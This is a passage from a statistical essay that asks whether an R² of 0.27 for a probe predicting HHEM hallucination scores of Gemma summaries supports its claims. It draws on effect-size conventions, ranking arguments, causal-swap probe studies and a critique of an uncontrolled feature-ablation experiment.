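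*FaithBench* (2024) itself reports 51.4%, with slightly different rules for borderline cases. Its 75 articles come from the same Vectara leaderboard as those in the hallucination study, but it selected articles on which automatic detectors, including HHEM, disagreed most. HHEM's accuracy is probably higher on all 1,006 articles than on these 75.

These figures also depend on a decision threshold, whereas the probe predicts the continuous score. HHEM might rank summaries better than its accuracy suggests, or it might put them on the right side of the threshold but space their scores incorrectly. The second problem appears in one of Vectara's own examples, where the source is "I am in California" and HHEM scores the statement "I am in United States" at 0.65, with 1 meaning fully supported. That is on the correct side of 0.5, but on the reversed scale used for the probe, a fully supported statement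 would get a hallucination score of 0.35.

#### From the judge to the people

To work out how well the probe predicts human ratings, a researcher would need HHEM's correlation with those ratings, but that alone would not be enough. If that correlation were 0.6, and the probe related to the human ratings only through HHEM's scores, the probe's correlation with the ratings would be 0.52 × 0.6, or 0.31, giving an R² of 0.10.

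But the probe could have picked up mainly the accurate part of HHEM's scores or mainly their errors. If the probe correlates with HHEM at 0.52 and HHEM correlates with people at 0.6, the probe's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.37 to nearly 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the other two correlations add up to more than 1, which would require HHEM to correlate with people at more than 0.85.

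The best solution is to test the probe on human ratings of a few hundred held-out summaries. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings shows whether the probe predicts hallucination as people see it. The correlation between the predictions and HHEM's error (its score minus the human rating) shows whether the probe has also learned HHEM's bias. Human ratings are noisy too, so two people should rate at least some of the summaries so that the researcher can estimate how reliable the ratings are.

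A better automatic judge would be a cheaper option. Tamber and colleagues gave a language model human annotations of other summaries of the same article before asking it to judge a new one. On FaithBench, this raised the best balanced accuracy from 69% to 84%. A researcher could use this method to rescore Gemma's summaries of those 75 articles and compare the new scores with the probe's held-out predictions. With so few articles, the standard error of an R² near 0.27 would be about 0.09, and the articles are unusually hard to judge. The comparison could therefore reveal a serious problem with the HHEM scores but not measure it precisely.

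## Judging whether a modest R² is large enough for the claim

An R² of 0.271 is large by the best-known convention in psychology. The corresponding correlation, 0.52, is so large by a newer convention that readers should suspect an overestimate. An engineer testing a sensor would consider the same result far too low to be useful. Each standard makes sense for the work it came from, but none was designed for probes.

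### Where the standards come from

Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, gives R² values of 0.02, 0.13 and 0.26 as small, medium and large. The same conventions appear in the 1988 edition of his handbook on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. He defined them through the ratio of explained to unexplained variance,

f² = R² / (1 − R²)

with cutoffs at 0.02, 0.15 and 0.35. The hallucination probe's f² is 0.271/0.729, or 0.37, so it just counts as large.

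Cohen meant the labels for planning studies. A psychologist testing whether eight variables predict an outcome has to guess the size of the effect before deciding how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the study needs 50 people if the effect is large, 107 if it is medium and 757 if it is small. Cohen intended a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer, and he admitted that he set the values subjectively.

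Jacob Cohen later told friends that he regretted suggesting his benchmarks for small, medium and large effects, according to Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. They argue that calling an effect "large" means nothing without a comparison, and they base their own benchmarks partly on published findings. One review of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology found an average of 0.19, with a quarter of them above 0.29. Funder and Ozer call a correlation of 0.30 large. They expect one of 0.40 or more to be a gross overestimate in most cases, because such figures often come from small studies. For example, in two experiments with 30 people each, unscrambling words associated with old age seemed to make people walk more slowly, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.38, but later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed.

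This suspicion applies less well to the hallucination probe. With 1,006 articles, the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about 0.47 to 0.57. Psychological studies also tend to relate one trait to behaviour that has many other causes, whereas researchers fit a probe to thousands of features to predict as well as they can. The correlation of 0.52 could still reflect something trivial, such as article length, but its size alone is no reason to think it is a fluke.

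Engineers set a high standard for R² because they need instruments to give accurate readings. A well-scaled instrument's typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the values it measures, so keeping the error to a tenth of the standard deviation requires an R² of 0.99. If temperatures varied with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a thermometer with an R² of 0.271 would typically be off by 4.3 °C, compared with 5 °C for writing down the average temperature every day.

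Researchers in some fields have based effect size benchmarks on their field's own results. Brydges (2019) collected effect sizes from meta-analyses in gerontology and took the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the correlations (0.12, 0.20 and 0.32) as small, medium and large. Researchers could do the same for probes, but *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* objects that such a distribution ignores each study's context, including its question, participants and methods. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, add that biases such as selective publication have inflated published effects, and that average effects differ too much between sub-disciplines for a general benchmark to be useful.

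These objections seem even stronger for probes. A collection of published R² values would list 0.88 for the latitude of a place alongside 0.27 for the hallucination score of a summary, even though the country alone predicts latitude almost perfectly. Garg writes that a raw probe score "has no intrinsic scale of evidential strength", and a table of percentiles would not provide that scale.

Sometimes a low R² is the best anyone can manage. In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for about 4,200 American families when a child was 15. They had nearly 13,000 variables, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best held-out R² was about 0.2 for the child's grades and the family's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and job loss. A simple model with four predictors did only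 somewhat worse.

An R² of 0.27 would have won that competition. But its outcomes were measured six years after the last survey, and much could have happened to a family in between that the surveys couldn't record. Gemma writes its summary right after reading the article, and at temperature 0 the article determines what it writes. The Challenge shows that rich data don't guarantee a high R², but we can't use it to estimate how high an R² to expect for Gemma.

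### Whether to square the correlation

Funder and Ozer also object to squaring correlations when judging the size of an effect. They borrow an example in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its result correlates twice as strongly with the payoff (0.894 versus 0.447). Squaring the correlations gives 80% and 20% of the variance, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much.

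They do allow that the squared correlation may be useful for measuring how well a model fits, which is how researchers use R² for a probe. The hallucination probe has a correlation of 0.52, explains 27% of the variance and cuts the typical error by 15%. All three figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the intended use.

None of these measures shows whether the differences in the score are worth predicting. Funder and Ozer imagine a world where years of education predict salary almost perfectly but each extra year adds only a dollar. Likewise, if every summary scored between 0.01 and 0.03, a probe could reach an R² of 0.9 even though all the summaries were nearly faultless. A paper should therefore report the spread of the scores in their original units.

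### The binomial effect size display

In 1982, Rosenthal and Rubin proposed the binomial effect size display as a more intuitive way to present a correlation. It describes 200 hypothetical patients, of whom half receive a treatment and half recover. The recovery rate is 50 + 100r/2 percent with the treatment and 50 − 100r/2 percent without it. For r = 0.52, the rates are 76% and 24%, which sounds far better than "27% of the variance". Applied to the probe, these rates would mean that 76% of the summaries it predicts to be bad are bad, compared with 24% of those it predicts to be good.

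The display is exact only if both variables have two values and each splits evenly. It overstates accuracy for continuous variables cut at their medians. Funder and Ozer note that 50 + 100r/3 is a closer approximation in that case. This gives 67% for the probe, which agrees with the arcsine formula, so the 76% is about nine points too high for jointly normal data.

The display can be much further off when the outcome is rare. If two groups are the same size and a share p of all the people in them have the outcome, the real gap between the groups' rates is

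2r √(p(1 − p))

This equals r only when p is one half. Funder and Ozer mention a correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, which meant 85 fewer heart attacks in a sample of 10,845, or 0.8%. The display would show a gap of three percentage points. A researcher who has the actual counts should report them, because they are easier to understand and need no conversion.

### When small effects add up

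Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit in one turn at bat comes from differences in skill. He assumed that players' true batting averages have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. A single turn is either a hit or not, so its variance is 0.270 × 0.730, or 0.197. The share due to skill is

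0.025² / 0.197 = 0.003

or about a third of 1%. When he put the question to psychologists and graduate students at Yale, the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

Skill still matters in baseball because players bat many times, and over a season of 550 turns the luck mostly averages out. We can calculate the effect with the formula for the noise ceiling of a score based on repeated samples. The variance in skill is 0.000625 in both calculations, but luck adds a variance of only about 0.196/550, or 0.000357, to a season's average. Skill therefore accounts for 0.000625/(0.000625 + 0.000357), or 64%, of the variance in season averages.

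James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, drafted a reply in 1986 arguing that the result should not have surprised anyone, because a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict even for someone who knows its exact probability. His argument is a good defence of a low R² for a probe that predicts whether one randomly sampled answer is wrong. It doesn't justify a low R² for the hallucination probe, which predicts a continuous score for a summary written without random sampling.

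Abelson's argument applies only if a probe's benefits accumulate. When a company uses the probe to decide which of a million summaries to check, a small average improvement per summary adds up to many fewer errors. But nothing accumulates for a reader who wants to know about a single summary. Abelson excludes variables that don't act repeatedly, such as summary measures of personality traits.

Errors also have to be independent to average out. Averaging a probe's predictions for 100 articles from one newspaper mostly cancels its random errors. But if the probe underestimates the score of every article written in that newspaper's style, averaging does not reduce that error.

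### Ranking and routing

Suppose a company can afford to recheck only a fifth of its summaries and picks those with the highest predictions. For normally distributed predictions, the selected summaries' average score exceeds the overall average by

r × σ_y × h/p

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the scores, p is the share selected and h is the height of the normal curve at the point where the selected group begins. For the top fifth, h/p is 0.28/0.20, or 1.40. With r = 0.52, the selected summaries score 0.73 standard deviations above average.

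| R² | Average of the top fifth, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of a perfect predictor's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 32% |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 71% |
| 1.00 | 1.40 | 100% |

The gain is proportional to r, not r², so a probe with an R² of only 0.07 would give half the gain of one with 0.27. Industrial psychologists have long used similar reasoning. Funder and Ozer mention the Taylor-Russell tables of 1939, which employers use to work out what percentage of the people they hire using a test will succeed in the job. By the same calculation, 79% of the summaries in the top fifth, as ranked by the probe with an R² of 0.27, would score above the median, compared with 50% of summaries picked at random.

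Suppose the scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. A stronger but more expensive model can rewrite one summary in five, and each rewritten summary scores 0.10. Rewriting a random fifth lowers the overall average to 0.42. Rewriting the fifth that the probe picks lowers it to 0.38, and a perfect predictor's picks would lower it to 0.34. The probe therefore achieves about half of the possible improvement over random selection, despite its seemingly poor R².

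The real benefit could be smaller. Articles that are hard for Gemma may also be hard for the stronger model, in which case the rewritten summaries would score above 0.10. A word-count model with an R² of 0.20 would also provide 86% of the probe's gain from selection.

### A verdict on one summary

The same probe is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a single summary. In the example above, a 95% prediction interval without the probe would extend 0.59 either side of the mean. With the probe, it extends 0.50 either side of the prediction, which is 15% narrower. If the probe predicts 0.70, the interval runs from 0.20 to past the top of the scale. Real hallucination scores aren't normally distributed, so these limits are rough, but a prediction of 0.70 is clearly compatible with both a fairly faithful summary and a completely hallucinated one.

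More extreme predictions are more informative. In jointly normal data, a summary whose prediction is higher than 95% of predictions has an 84% chance of scoring above the median. That might justify a warning label, which does little harm if wrong, but not automatic deletion, since about one in six such summaries would score below the median.

So an R² of 0.27 can support "this probe finds the riskier summaries" but not "this probe can tell whether this summary is hallucinated".

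### Whether the information is present

Any R² reliably above the floor is enough to support the claim that activations contain information about the target. If article length and word counts give an R² of 0.05, and adding the activations raises it to 0.07 with a standard error of 0.005 on the difference, the gain supports the claim even though it is too small for almost any practical use.

The claim is also weaker than it may sound. Garg cites the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no representation can carry more information about a target than its input does. Gemma computes its activations from the prompt, so any information they carry about the coming summary was already in the prompt in some form. A network can make that information easier to extract, and a probe that beats a good text baseline is evidence that the network has done so.

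A low R², like the hallucination study's result at layer 18, is poor evidence for the opposite claim, that the information is absent.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even a perfect R² doesn't show that a model uses the information a probe finds, because a model can carry information that has no effect on its output. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes in the expected way.

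#### Probes that predict well along unused directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how badly R² can mislead here. They probed Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, for the birth years of 8,000 people. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its prediction depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction. To test whether the model used a direction, they took two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's position along the direction with the second person's and left everything else alone:

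new activation = a₁ + (v·a₂ − v·a₁) v

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two people's activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The prompt then continued "was born in 19", and the researchers checked whether the model's expected decade moved towards the 1980s.

They compared three ways of finding a direction. Ordinary regression and ridge regression are fitted to predict the birth year. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the direction to make the swaps work as well as possible, regardless of how well it predicts the birth year. They scaled the birth years to a variance of 1, so each probe's R² is 1 minus its mean squared error.

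| Direction found by | R² on the data used to fit it | Approximate held-out R² | Squared error in decade after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 0.93 | 0.62 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.31 | not reported | 6.4 |

Making no swap also gives an error of 13.7, so the direction with the highest R² on the fitted data had essentially no effect on the model's answer. The direction with the greatest effect had an R² of only 0.31, close to the hallucination probe's. The held-out figures come from separate probes fitted to 80% of the people. They correctly favour ridge regression, but a reader who saw only the 0.62 would probably be impressed.

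In the other test, the problem did not show up in held-out data. Emneby and colleagues used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where they could calculate the correct output for any change to the activations. Ordinary regression had less than a tenth of ridge regression's error on held-out sequences, but moving the activations along the directions it found had virtually no effect on the output. Moving them along the ridge directions mostly changed the output as expected.

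The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, ridge regression gives each direction the weight

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is its covariance with the target, s² is the variance of the activations along it, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. With the λ of zero in ordinary regression, a tiny covariance can produce a huge weight if the activations hardly vary along a direction.

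Suppose a direction has nothing to do with birth year and the activations along it have a standard deviation of 0.01. With 8,000 examples, chance alone would typically give it a covariance of about 0.0001 with the scaled birth year. Ordinary regression would then give it a weight of about 1.1, while ridge regression with the λ of 10,000 that worked best for Llama would give it about 0.0001. The small transformer's data had no sampling noise because it included every possible sequence up to a length of eight, but ordinary regression still put 92% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance.

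For Llama, ordinary regression spreads its weight over many directions, so some combination of them might matter even if each one alone does nothing. The researchers tested this by running DAS on the 100 directions with the largest weights and found no combination with a real effect, but those 100 held only about a third of the squared weight.

Ridge regression isn't guaranteed to find a direction that the model uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the λ that made the swaps work best, so the good result for ridge depended on causal tests. Even then, the swap removed only about half of the error. They also tested only one large language model, on a property for which earlier work had already found a usable direction.

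The hallucination probe probably avoids the specific problem with ordinary regression, which can find directions the model doesn't use. As λ grows, ridge weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, which is also how partial least squares builds its first component. But avoiding this one problem is not evidence that Gemma uses the directions the probe found. Suresh and colleagues needed an intervention to show that.

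#### Switching off ten features

They ran one on the layer 11 features. To choose which features to switch off, they ranked all 16,384 by their "variable importance in projection":

VIPⱼ = √( D Σ S_c wⱼ_c² / Σ S_c )

D is the number of features, S_c is how much of the variation in the hallucination score component c accounts for, and wⱼ_c is the weight of feature j in that component. The sums run over the four components. A feature therefore ranks highly if it has a large weight in the components that account for the most variation in the score.

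They took the ten features with the highest values and set them to zero while Gemma processed the article. The autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly, so they added back the part it normally misses to make the removal of the ten features the only change. Gemma then wrote a new summary, again at temperature 0, and HHEM scored it. For the 252 articles whose original summaries had the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

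This is better evidence of use than any R², because it shows that changing the activations changed the summaries. It is much weaker evidence that these ten features made the summaries bad, because Suresh and colleagues report no control in which they switched off ten random features. That control is essential because they chose the worst summaries.

Summaries picked for their terrible scores would tend to improve after almost any disturbance, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose the average score over all articles is 0.5 and the disturbance does nothing to that average or to the spread of the scores. If the old and new scores correlate at ρ, the expected new average for the worst group is

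0.5 + ρ(0.91 − 0.5)

A ρ of 0.54 gives 0.72, so a useless disturbance could produce the whole reported drop if it reshuffled the scores enough. Readers can't tell how much it reshuffled them, because the paper gives neither the overall average nor the results for the other 754 articles.

The feature ranking adds another doubt. The formula squares the weights, which removes their signs, so a feature associated with good summaries can rank as highly as one associated with bad summaries. Suresh and colleagues call the ten features the "primary drivers" of hallucination, but their ranking can't establish that all ten rise with the score. There is little reason to expect that switching off a feature associated with good summaries would reduce hallucination.

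The examples in the appendix are also mixed. For the article about older people's care in Wales, the new summary just describes what the passage is about, so it has fewer claims that could lower its HHEM score. For the story about the teenager with cancer, the new summary is clearly better than the vague original because it gives his name, age and diagnosis. Rating how much of each article the summaries cover would show which kind of change is more common.

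Several inexpensive controls would make the result much easier to interpret:

1. Switch off many random sets of ten equally active features and compare the drops.
2. Run the test on all 1,006 articles. If the best summaries get worse by about as much as the worst ones improve, the disturbance has only reshuffled the scores.
3. Choose the ten features using half of the articles and test them on the other half.
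4. Strengthen the features instead of removing them. If they cause hallucination, the scores should rise.

The same paper applies a stricter test to its image model. Suresh and colleagues added a single feature's direction to the activations for 32 neutral images, and counted the feature as steerable only if the model relabelled all 32 as that feature's concept. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to make the model label 32 unrelated images as the same object. Lower hallucination scores among the worst summaries are a much less specific prediction, and many different disturbances could produce them.
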